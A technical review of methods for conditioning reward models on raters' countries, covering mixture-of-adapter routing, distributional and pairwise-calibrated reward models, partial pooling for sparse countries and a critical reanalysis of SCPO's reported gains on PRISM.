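Sun and colleagues report that dense models spread their probability more evenly over the survey options than CuMA does (an entropy of about 1.38, against 1.17), which they take as evidence of collapse. But an even spread is the correct prediction for an evenly divided country. Their stronger evidence is that CuMA's probabilities are closer to the real answer distributions, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.187 on Llama against 0.221 for full fine-tuning.

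So CuMA's gain is probably real, but the theorem doesn't explain it. A more likely explanation is that the router uses the profile at every layer, which makes the profile hard to leave out of the model's computation.

### From a policy to a reward model

CuMA trains a policy, but its Community Alignment scores are the most relevant to reward modelling because that task is to predict which answer a person chose. Sun and colleagues don't report splitting the data by person, so some raters may appear in both the training and test sets.

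Their win rates for written answers are weaker evidence. On Qwen3 after GRPO, CuMA beat the base model 78.2% of the time on Community Alignment, compared with 68.5% for full fine-tuning, but GPT-4o both supplied the training reward and judged the answers. Sun and colleagues report that this judge agreed with people's actual choices 89.8% of the time on PRISM, which needs an independent check because it is far above LoRe's 71.0% on the same data set.

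To turn CuMA into a reward model, a developer would replace the layer that predicts the next word with a reward head and train on the Bradley-Terry loss plus the balancing penalty. The router would also need to change because it chooses experts token by token and can send two answers to the same prompt through different experts. If one pair of experts tends to produce higher scores than another, that difference stays in the score gap, and an answer could win because of its route. The developer can avoid this by computing the route once, from the prompt and profile, and using it for every answer.

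Routing is also slower. At rank 8, CuMA took 124.5 milliseconds to produce its first token, compared with 45.5 for a single LoRA adapter. A classifier-based reward model generates no text, so time to first token is the closest guide to how long it would take to score an answer. Best-of-16 would repeat this delay for every answer, although the system could encode the profile once and store it.

### Adding a country

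Adding a country with its own reward head requires fitting 4,096 weights while the backbone stays frozen. With shared components, it requires fitting perhaps 8 or 32. An adapter can start at zero, so the new country begins with the global model's scores and diverges from them as ratings arrive. None of these steps changes any other country's scores, whereas retraining a shared model on new data from Chile can shift the scores for Japan.

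CuMA needs no new weights for a new country. The developer writes "a resident of Slovenia", and the text encoder places that description somewhere near its neighbours. This works only as well as the encoder's associations, which have not been checked against ratings from Slovenia.

A network that generates adapters goes one step further. It takes the description of a country and outputs the adapter's weights directly, which gives every country its own adapter without separate training. Size is the difficulty. If the network's last hidden layer has 256 units and must output all 65,536 weights of a rank-8 adapter for one matrix, its output layer alone has $256 \times 65{,}536 = 16.8$ million weights, as many as the matrix being adapted. A cheaper version shares $B$ and $A$ across countries and generates only the eight numbers $z_c$ between them:

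$$\Delta W_c = B\,\mathrm{diag}(z_c)\,A$$

The output layer then has 2,048 weights. This applies the same shared-component idea inside the backbone instead of at the head. The network will still generate an adapter for a country unlike any in the training data, and its output will not show that the adapter is a guess.

### When separate modules are worth it

Researchers have not settled when separate adapters work better than one shared model given a text label. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, describe earlier modular work as "leaving open when modularization is preferable to a shared conditional policy". They trained separate LoRA adapters for styles of assistance, such as warm, impersonal, concise and thorough, and a router that infers the wanted style from the request. In evaluations by a language model, the adapters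 fitted users' preferences better than a prompt describing the style. But the researchers assigned the users' preferences and models provided the feedback, so the result may not hold for real preferences that differ by country.

Separate modules are most justified when countries often have opposite preferences, each country has enough ratings to train its module, and a model with a text label has failed the label-swap test. A developer can start with the label, add shared-component heads if the swap test shows that the model ignores it, and move to adapters only if the backbone lacks the features that distinguish the countries. Each step has to predict new raters' preferences better than the one before it.

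Sparse modules, where only a few of many adapters are active, can fail in ways that average accuracy hides:

- The router can send nearly everything to a few experts. On Qwen3 without profile routing, removing the balancing penalty raised CuMA's Wasserstein distance from 0.197 to 0.266.
- If every expert contributes a little to every answer, the separation disappears. Letting all eight experts act at once lowered accuracy from 50.64% to 48.08%.
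- A small change in the profile can switch experts. A user who turns 56 could see two answers change places although their country, and their taste, stayed the same.

The developer can easily check for the last failure by changing one detail of the profile that shouldn't matter, rescoring a fixed set of answer pairs and counting how many pairs change order.

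## Predicting and scoring a distribution of preferences

Giving a reward model a country label, either in the prompt or by using it to select an adapter, replaces one worldwide average with one average per country, but each answer still gets a single score within a country. On most topics in the World Values Survey, more than 80% of the variation is among people in the same country. Most of the disagreement among raters therefore remains after conditioning, and training has to reduce it to that one score.

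### What a single score averages

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what happens to the disagreement. When raters differ in ways that the reward model has no information about, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity named after an old voting rule. For the raters of country $c$ it is

$$\mathrm{BC}_c(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P_c(a \succ b)$$

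where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $P_c(a \succ b)$ is the share of the country's raters who choose $a$ over $b$. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often. It doesn't mention countries, but it applies unchanged to the raters under each label.

Suppose a user asks for a condolence letter, and the policy can write a plain one, one with a line of blessing, or one with a long prayer. Suppose also that 60% of raters in the user's country prefer the plain letter, then the blessing, then the prayer, while the other 40% prefer the blessing, then the prayer, then the plain letter.

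| Letter | Share against plain | Share against blessing | Share against prayer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Blessing | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Prayer | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The plain letter beats each of the others by 60 to 40, yet the blessing letter has the highest Borda count. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores are 1.55 for the blessing letter, 1.24 for the plain letter and 0 for the prayer letter. These scores imply that 58% of the country prefer the blessing letter to the plain one, but only 40% actually do. If the developer leaves the prayer letter out of the training data, the plain letter comes first. The order of two answers can therefore depend on whether raters also saw a third.

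This result is defensible, since nobody ranks the blessing last and 40% of raters rank the plain letter last. Losing information about how strongly people feel is harder to defend. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users are well-off and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training then suppresses the information, which slightly pleases the majority and badly hurts the few who need it. The Borda count uses only where each rater places an answer among the others, so a first-place answer counts the same whether the rater badly needs it or only slightly prefers it. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

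Borda counts also reward dishonest ratings. If the 60% camp falsely claimed to prefer the prayer to the blessing, the averages would become 60% for plain, 40% for blessing and 50% for prayer, so the camp's favourite, plain, would win.

### A spread for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. In the simpler version, the distribution is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. When a rater with label $c$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the loss is

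$$-\ln \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x,y_1,c) - \mu(x,y_2,c)}{\sqrt{\sigma(x,y_1,c)^2 + \sigma(x,y_2,c)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The original has no $c$. A developer can add it by putting the country in the prompt, or by giving each country its own two linear heads, one for the mean and one for the variance. If two answers' means differ by 1, the model predicts that 92% of raters prefer the first when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2.

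The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of evenly spaced scores $u_1, \dots, u_n$. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a score drawn for the preferred answer exceeds one drawn for the other, with ties counted as half. This distribution can have two peaks, one for people who like an answer and one for people who strongly dislike it.

The paper measures how much hidden context remains with $r^2$, the variance of the mean scores across answers divided by the total variance, which also includes the spread around each mean. It tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With scores modeled as bell curves, $r^2$ was 0.89 when the model trained on the helpfulness ratings alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness ratings alone, and 0.53 on both without labels to tell them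 apart. A developer could compare $r^2$ with and without country labels. If adding the labels barely raises $r^2$, most of the hidden context is something other than country.

The spread can also guide the choice of answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the lowest 1% of its categorical distribution cut this to 13%, but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%. Within a country, scoring by a low percentile would favour answers that few people hate, though those answers would probably be blander.

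*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying all of a reward model's predicted means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no predicted choice. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, and each pair carries one country's label, so the means and standard deviations for a single country can also be rescaled without changing any predicted choice. A standard deviation of 2 under "Japan" and 1 under "Chile" is therefore not evidence that Japanese raters disagree more than Chilean ones.

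The proposed remedy adds two yes-or-no labels to single answers, saying whether the answer passes a low bar $\tau_1$ and a high bar $\tau_2$. If shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of people say yes, then with $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$,

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

A country's scores for an answer can be modelled as a normal distribution, with the threshold for "acceptable" at 0 and the threshold for "very good" at 1. If 84% of the country's raters call the answer at least acceptable and 16% call it very good, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If the shares in another country are 69% and 31%, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 1. Fang and colleagues took their "acceptable" and "very good" labels from other reward models and AI judges, which would not measure disagreement within a country. PRISM's ratings from 1 to 100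 could supply the labels, but a country whose raters avoid the top of the scale would then seem to disagree less than it does.

Even with the scale fixed, the formula draws the two answers' scores independently, as if different people judged each one. A model can therefore predict every split correctly and still describe the disagreement wrongly. In the earlier country, 70% of raters want as much formality as possible and 30% want as little as possible, so each of the three pairs of answers splits 70–30. A single score per answer can't reproduce these splits. Bell curves can, but only if the model gives one of the two extreme answers a wide spread and the other almost none, even though raters are equally divided over both.

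### Several reward models for one country

Two reward models reproduce this country exactly: one that likes formality, with a weight of 0.7, and one that dislikes it, with a weight of 0.3. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, develop this idea. A set of $k$ reward models with weights $\alpha_j$ that sum to 1 predicts that the share of people who prefer $y_1$ is the total weight of the models that score it higher:

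$$\hat p(x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big]$$

The set is pairwise calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if the average squared difference between $\hat p$ and the true share $p$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The paper proves that a set of size proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is always enough. If we draw $k$ people at random and use their rankings as the set, the expected squared error of their vote on a pair is $p(1-p)/k$. This is at most $1/(4k)$, so ten people give an expected error of at most 0.025.

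Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues build one step by step. Each new model $r_j$ trains on whatever the existing set has left unexplained, $\varepsilon_j = p - \hat p$, with the loss

$$\Big(\varepsilon_j - \sigma\big(r_j(x,y_1) - r_j(x,y_2)\big)\Big)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The weights are then refitted to minimize the squared error of the whole set. The method needs several ratings per pair but no rater IDs.

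The researchers trained sets of eight models on four data sets, starting from Llama 3 8B. On new prompts, sets of two to four models usually had a lower error than any single model that always sides with the majority, and the gains tapered off at around six models. Always siding with the majority is a weak baseline, because when 70% of people prefer an answer, it counts as predicting 100%, for a squared error of 0.09. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 70% from the gap between two answers' scores, but the comparison doesn't include one. The stronger argument for a set is that it can represent groups whose preferences don't fit on any single scale.

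To add a country label, a developer could share the reward models across countries and fit only the weights, $\alpha_{jc}$, for each country. With eight models, each country has seven free weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits weights for each rater over a shared set of reward functions, as LoRe does, which requires rater IDs. The predicted share of a country's raters who prefer an answer is then the fraction whose personal reward function favours it.

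The members of a set may not correspond to real groups, because many different mixtures produce the same pairwise shares. For example, a member that often favours religious answers may not match any actual community. Pairwise shares also don't determine which of several answers most people would put first. Full rankings carry more information, and CoVal and PRISM can supply them. *MoPLEx* (2026) trains a mixture on rankings, with one adapter for each component. Each component uses the Plackett-Luce model, which applies Luce's rule to the top place, then to the second place among the remaining answers, and so on. On data with several criteria and groups of annotators, *MoPLEx* reports 15.2% better ranking accuracy than baselines with a single ranking model or a mixture of Bradley-Terry models.

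### Lasting disagreement and indecision

A 50–50 split in a country's forced choices can mean that two groups disagree, that everyone is unsure, or that nobody cares which option they pick. Only the first case justifies modelling separate preferences, but Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a developer cannot distinguish the three from anonymous forced choices, however many they collect.

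Asking some raters the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from indecision. Code the two choices as +1 and −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance between people's own average choices. Then

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person contradicts their earlier choice. A "no preference" option reveals the people who don't care. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, and the formula assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first.

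Repeat ratings would also improve the estimate of how much a country label can explain. In the two-country example, where 70% prefer the formal answer in A and 30% in B, two random raters disagree half the time. If people contradict their own earlier rating 20% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.6. The country averages are +0.4 and −0.4, with a variance of 0.16, so country accounts for 16% of all the variation in the ratings and 27% (0.16/0.6) of the lasting disagreement.

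### Scoring a predicted distribution

Log loss is the natural score for individual choices. It is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gave to each person's choice. When people disagree, even a model that predicts the true shares has a loss above zero. For a 70–30 split the minimum is 0.61, so a developer should look at how far a model's loss is above that minimum.

If a reward model is calibrated, about 70% of raters choose the first answer among all the pairs where it predicts 70%. Calibration has to be checked separately for each country. In the two-country example, the global reward model predicts 50% for everyone. Half of all raters do choose the formal answer, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall, even though its prediction is off by 20 points in each country.

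Any such check is noisy when few people rate each pair. Halpern and colleagues show that even a perfect model has a measured squared error of $p(1-p)/n$ on average when $n$ people rate each pair. If ten raters are spread evenly over Community Alignment's five countries, each country has two, and for a 70–30 split the noise alone is 0.105. This noise is the same for every model on the same data, so comparisons between models remain fair, but the raw error doesn't measure how far a model's predictions are from the true split.

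For questions with several options, researchers usually compare the predicted shares $P$ with the real shares $Q$ by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 with logarithms to base 2, and its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Both treat options as unordered, so they penalise mistaking "very favourable" for "somewhat favourable" as much as mistaking it for "very unfavourable". The earth mover's distance (the Wasserstein distance) is better for a graded scale. It adds up the gaps between the two cumulative distributions, and dividing by the number of options minus one puts it between 0 and 1. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) uses this distance as a training loss. It found that items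 on which raters hold opposite views are the hardest to predict, and suggests assigning more raters to them.

### Why a score needs a baseline

Papers often report one minus the distance or one minus the divergence, and the choice strongly affects how good a prediction looks. When asked about the United States re-establishing relations with Cuba, 78% of Argentines approved, 8% disapproved and 14% gave no opinion. The table scores some predictions of these answers that require no knowledge of Argentina.

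| Prediction for Argentina | One minus JS distance | One minus JS divergence | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Everyone approves | 0.65 | 0.88 | infinite |
| Average of Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Venezuela | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Argentina's real shares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A uniform guess gets 0.84 on one of these scales, which could look like a good result. The earth mover's distance is no stricter, since a uniform guess gets 0.91 on Argentines' opinion of Cuba itself, measured on a four-point scale with undecided people left out. A conditioned model should have to beat both the uniform guess and the average of the other countries, on the same questions and the same measure. The scores of Oh and colleagues' country models on GlobalOpinionQA need the same comparison.

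*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts answer shares for 131 countries on GlobalOpinionQA without training on any survey answers. For each question, the method builds demographic groups from public statistics, has a language model write several perspectives per group, answers the question from each perspective and averages the results. Across four models, the Jensen-Shannon distance to the real shares was 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for a prompt that only names the country.

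The baselines include neither a uniform guess nor an average of other countries. That matters because Wu and colleagues read the models' probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies the gaps between logits by ten and turns a 60–40 split into 98–2. A single prompt then puts nearly all the probability on one answer, and in the Argentine example even the right single answer is 0.35 away from the true distribution. Averaging many perspectives undoes this sharpening, so part of the gain may come from flatter predictions. Weighting all groups equally also worked slightly better than weighting them by population share, so the method's estimates of group size did not produce the gain.

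A competing method that fine-tunes directly on the survey shares had distances from 0.217 to 0.539, depending on the starting model. If the table had included a uniform guess for comparison, it would probably have shown that the 0.539 came from a failed training run.

### Whose opinions existing reward models match

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) derives an opinion distribution from an ordinary reward model. The model receives a survey question with its list of options and scores each option as the answer. Luce's rule then converts the scores into shares, reversing the conversion from survey shares to reward gaps.

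Alignment with a group is the average over questions of 1 − d/d_max, where d is the distance between the predicted answers and the group's real answers, and d_max is the largest possible distance. Elle used the earth mover's distance for OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions with ordered answer choices from American surveys, and the Jensen-Shannon distance for PRISM.

Seven open reward models from 2023 ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 in overall alignment on PRISM, and alignment depended more on the model than on the group. The ranking of groups by alignment was much steadier across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. People from the American South and people with less formal education matched the models best, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views matched worst. OpinionQA covers only Americans, so this ranking does not extend to other countries.

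A uniform guess might produce much the same ranking of groups. People with strong ideologies tend to give concentrated answers, while the answers of groups with mixed opinions are close to evenly spread. A reward model that gives similar scores to all short survey options would therefore match the mixed groups best without sharing their views. Elle's statistical tests show that the differences between groups are consistent, but the paper doesn't include the uniform baseline needed to rule this out. The size of the scores also matters, since Luce's rule turns a gap of 2.28 into a 91–9 split and half that gap into 76–24. Fitting one scaling constant on separate questions would make the predicted shares easier to trust.

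Elle then tried to steer the models towards 12 kinds of demographic trait with three prompts: a short self-description ("I was born as a female"), an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey-style question about the trait with its answer filled in. The effects were statistically significant but small (0.086, 0.148 and 0.064, respectively), and in most cases the models matched the group better without the prompt. When choosing between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, two of five models became more likely to reward the stereotype and one became less likely.

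These reward models were not trained to use a description of the reader, so their weak response to one is unsurprising. Pitis and colleagues' reward model used the context far better after training on pairs of responses whose preference order reverses when the context changes. A developer who adds "The user lives in Chile" to the prompt of a reward model without such training will probably get a result closer to Elle's.

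## Training on countries with few ratings

Modelling how opinions differ within a country takes even more ratings than modelling its average opinion, and most countries supply few. If a developer has ratings from only five Slovenians, a model fitted to those ratings alone would learn the tastes of five people, while the same ratings would barely affect a global model.

### Partial pooling

Statisticians handle this problem with partial pooling, which mixes a group's own average with the average over all groups. Gelman and Hill (2007), in *Multilevel linear models*, explain it with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes across 85 Minnesota counties. Lac Qui Parle had the highest county average, but only two of its homes were measured. Counties with little data often look extreme because chance has the largest effect on averages of few measurements. A single average for the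 whole state would avoid this problem, but it would hide the differences between counties, and the survey's purpose was to find the counties with high radon.

For a reward model, let $\bar d_c$ be the average lean of $n$ raters in country $c$ towards one of two answers, and $m$ the average over all countries. The partially pooled estimate is

$$\hat d_c = w\,\bar d_c + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+k}, \qquad k = \frac{s_{\text{within}}^2}{s_{\text{between}}^2}$$

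The weight comes from balancing two errors. The country's own average carries a chance error with variance $s_{\text{within}}^2/n$, and the global average misses the country's real departure from it, which has variance $s_{\text{between}}^2$. The expected squared error of the mixture is therefore

$$w^2\,\frac{s_{\text{within}}^2}{n} + (1-w)^2\, s_{\text{between}}^2$$

and the formula for $w$ gives its lowest point.

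If 10% of the variation lies between countries, then $k = 0.9/0.1 = 9$, so the global average counts as much as nine local ratings. In the radon data, it counted as much as about five measurements. The table shows the effect when 80% of a country's raters choose the formal answer and raters worldwide are evenly split.

| Independent ratings | Weight on the country | Estimated share for the formal answer | Reward gap |
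|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 61% | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 71% | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 78% | 1.24 |
| No pooling | 1 | 80% | 1.39 |

The ratings have to be independent, so twenty comparisons by one person deserve a much lower weight than one comparison each by twenty people.

The global average is often the wrong target for shrinkage. In *The importance of group level predictors in multilevel models* (2023), a blog post on estimating opinion in the 50 American states, Gelman warns that a model without region and past voting pulls small states towards the national average, "which is a mistake". A developer could replace $m$ with a prediction based on the country's region or survey results. If region explained half of the variation between countries, $k$ would double to 18 and five Slovenian ratings would get a weight of only 0.22. The rest of the estimate would come from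 Slovenia's neighbours instead of the global average.

In a reward model, the developer can pool the weights of each country's reward head by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma\big(v_c^\top (e(x,y_c) - e(x,y_r))\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_c - v_{\text{global}}\rVert^2$$

The sum grows with each new pair but the penalty doesn't, so a country's head moves away from the global head when the country has many ratings and stays close to it when the country has few. The developer can set $\lambda$ by hiding most of a well-covered country's ratings, training on the rest, and checking which value gives the best predictions of the hidden ones.

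### Pooling people's rating scales

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested partial pooling on PRISM's individual raters. He trained one reward model on everyone's preferences, then fitted a line for each rater that converts the model's score $r$ into the score the rater would give on PRISM's slider:

$$s = \alpha_j\, r + \beta_j$$

The two numbers that define each rater's line were then shrunk towards the average over raters, more strongly for people with fewer ratings. Predictions of people's scores for new answers were off by 25.5 points with one shared line, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater and 23.3 with shrunken lines. The separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the shared line, and the shrunken lines needed five. With about three ratings per person, the shrunken lines did worse than the shared line.

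The share of preference pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%, because a line with positive slope doesn't change the order of the scores. Most of the improvement came from the constant $\beta_j$, which cancels out of every preference pair. A developer who pools only the estimates of how each country uses the scale would get the same best-of-N choices. To change those choices, the pooling has to cover the weights that determine the order of the answers, as the penalty above does.

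Raj also tested whether six background features, including region, could replace each rater's own line. Only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in $\beta_j$. Shrinkage helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. Raj recommends checking how shrinkage affects minority raters, since people from underrepresented groups may have fewer ratings, in which case their estimates move furthest towards the average. A small country with unusual preferences faces the same risk.

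### How SCPO chooses and weights pairs

Oh and colleagues presented Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO) at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The method selects and weights training pairs by comparing a country's ratings with a global reward model's scores.

For each preference pair from a country, let $r_+$ be the global model's score for the answer the rater chose and $r_-$ its score for the answer the rater rejected.

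1. The filter keeps the pair only if the global model's probability for the rater's choice, $\sigma(r_+ - r_-)$, is below a threshold $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$ only pairs on which the global model and the rater disagree remain. At 0.7 the filter also keeps pairs on which the global model weakly agrees.
2. Each remaining pair gets the weight $W = \min\big(e^{(r_+ - r_-)/\beta},\, 1\big)$, so a pair counts for less the more strongly the global model prefers the rejected answer.
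3. A copy of the global model then trains on the country's pairs with the loss $-W \ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)$.

One South African rater asked how many countries use the death penalty. The rater preferred an answer that gave a figure, 53, to one that called a precise number difficult to provide. The global model scored them −0.06 and 1.02, so its probability for the rater's choice was $\sigma(-1.08) = 0.25$. The pair passes the filter and, with $\beta = 1$, gets a weight of $e^{-1.08} = 0.34$. It counts for about a third of a full pair. (One passage of the paper calls a pair divergent when this probability is high, but the formula and the examples treat a low probability as divergent.)

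The weight changes which pairs drive the training. Under the ordinary loss, the force with which a pair pushes the two scores apart is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for the rater's choice. Strong disagreements push hardest. When the global model prefers the rejected answer and $\beta = 1$, the weight equals $p/(1-p)$, so at the start of training the push becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-p) = p$$

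The strongest disagreements now have the smallest push. The South African pair's push falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and the pairs on which the global model is undecided matter most.

### Results in seven countries

Oh and colleagues used the seven countries outside Britain and the United States that had more than 20 raters in PRISM. In each country, 85% of the raters supplied training data and the other 15% supplied test data. They started from a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Tülu 3 family. "Plain" in the table means ordinary fine-tuning on all of a country's pairs. For the small model, the SCPO column gives results for the tuned version ($\tau = 0.7$, $\beta = 1.1$). For the larger model, it gives results for weighting without the filter, which did best on average. The figures are the percentages of test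 pairs that each model ranked the same way as the rater.

| Country | Small, global | Small, plain | Small, SCPO | 8B, global | 8B, plain | 8B, SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 61.8 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | 60.3 | 66.2 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
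| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 52.2 | 52.7 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | 66.1 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 | 63.4 | 62.6 | 62.9 | 63.0 |

Training on country data improved the small model by 3.6 points, and SCPO added another 1.3. Neither step made much difference for the larger model. Even after tuning, its filtered and weighted version averaged 61.8, below the unmodified global model.

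Filtering without weighting lowered the small model's average to 46.9 and the larger one's to 39.1, both worse than random guessing. In every pair that remains after filtering with $\tau = 0.5$, the rater chose the answer that the global model scored lower, so a model can fit all the data by reversing the global model's preferences. Reversing them completely would give 41.4 for the small model and 37.4 for the larger one, which ended up close to that.

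The best evidence for the SCPO filter is a control in which Oh and colleagues kept the same number of pairs, chosen at random. With the small model and the same weighting, the filter averaged 63.7, compared with 60.3 for random selection and 61.1 for all the data. Choosing pairs by the global model's scores therefore did better than just using fewer pairs.

The SCPO paper describes the method as up to 280% more data-efficient, since it trains on a third to a half of the pairs. This reduces computing but not the number of ratings needed, because the global model can only sort pairs that people in the country have already judged.

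### How much the results can bear

Kirk and colleagues list 91 PRISM participants born in South Africa, 69 in Mexico, 63 in Chile and 47 in Israel, so a test set with 15% of a country's raters has only 7 to 14 people. Under the assumptions used earlier to compare two models, the 95% interval around SCPO's average gain of 1.3 points would extend roughly 4 points either side.

The paper's headline gain of "up to 7 points" comes from Mexico, where SCPO with untuned settings reached 67.7% accuracy, against 60.9% for plain fine-tuning. But the Mexican accuracies move in steps of 1/122, which implies 122 test pairs, so the gain amounts to about eight pairs in a test set rated by about ten people. The paper's error bars (±1.8 points for this result) come from reshuffling the training data three times and don't include the uncertainty from having so few test raters.

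Picking the largest of seven noisy gains also exaggerates it. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2008), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend partial pooling for this too. In their example, which estimates the effects of an infant health programme at eight sites, pooling moves the least certain estimates most towards the overall effect. Mexico's 6.7-point gain would shrink a long way towards the seven-country average, which was 0.6 points with the same settings.

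Oh and colleagues tried nine values of $\tau$ and eleven of $\beta$, and chose the ones that scored highest on the same accuracy measure as the main results. The paper describes no separate validation raters. If the sweeps used the test raters, some of the 1.3 points comes from choosing settings that did well on those raters by chance. The random-filter control has the same weakness, because it tests the filter at its best threshold. The results also vary from run to run. With what appear to be the same settings, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the small model averages 62.7 in the main results and 61.0 in the sweep, a difference larger than SCPO's gain.

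The scores on GlobalOpinionQA look more impressive. They are one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the small model's predicted shares and the real ones:

| Country | Global model | Group Preference Optimization | SCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 83.0 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
| Mexico | 84.0 | 83.4 | 92.5 |
| Canada | 82.9 | 83.7 | 91.9 |
| Australia | 82.1 | 82.8 | 81.8 |

The average of 89.7 excludes South Africa because GlobalOpinionQA has no data for it. It also excludes New Zealand and Israel because plain fine-tuning had beaten SCPO there on PRISM, so it covers only countries where SCPO had already done well. Oh and colleagues excluded these two countries in an earlier draft, *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, and still did so in the final paper, although the tuned version of SCPO now beats plain fine-tuning in Israel.

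The table has no column for plain fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the filter and weights produced the improvement or whether any training on PRISM would have. It also has no uniform-guess baseline, and SCPO's training may have raised the scores just by making the predicted shares more even.

Because PRISM's ratings are in English, Oh and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that the models predict preferences in Spanish or Hebrew.

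### Noise, extreme views or culture

Oh and colleagues discount strong disagreements with the global model for two reasons. They want a country's model to learn subtle differences without absorbing extreme views, and they consider a choice against a strong global consensus more likely to be a mistake. The 2026 paper gives both reasons, but the earlier draft gives only the first.

Some examples support the second reason. One of the most divergent answers in PRISM estimates how many slices a cheesecake will give, then runs on into stray program code. A Chilean reward model should not learn from a rater who preferred that answer.

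But the global model also makes mistakes. A Canadian asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese. One reply addressed the question, and the other continued writing as the user: "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language". The rater sensibly preferred the first. The global model scored the first reply −1.5 and the second 4.75, so the pair's weight is $e^{-6.25}$, or about 0.002, and SCPO almost ignores a correct judgment that has nothing to do with Canada.

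*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models the share of correct labels as depending on the raters' ability and on how far apart the two answers are. In one worked example where both answers come from the same language model, about 67.5% of labels are correct. Errors are therefore most common on close pairs, which is a problem for SCPO because it gives these pairs nearly full weight. PRISM has many close pairs because, from the second turn on, both replies come from the same model.

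The argument from noise also assumes that the country mostly agrees with the global model. Suppose one choice in ten is a random slip, and a Chilean rater picks an answer to which the global model gives a 5% chance. If Chileans share the global view, the probability that this choice was a slip is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 53\%$$

If 95% of Chileans prefer that answer, the probability that the rating is noise is 6%. The same rating is probably noise in one case and almost certainly reflects culture in the other, and the size of the disagreement isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. This matters most for pairs where the local and global majorities prefer different answers, because those are the pairs a country label is meant to help predict.

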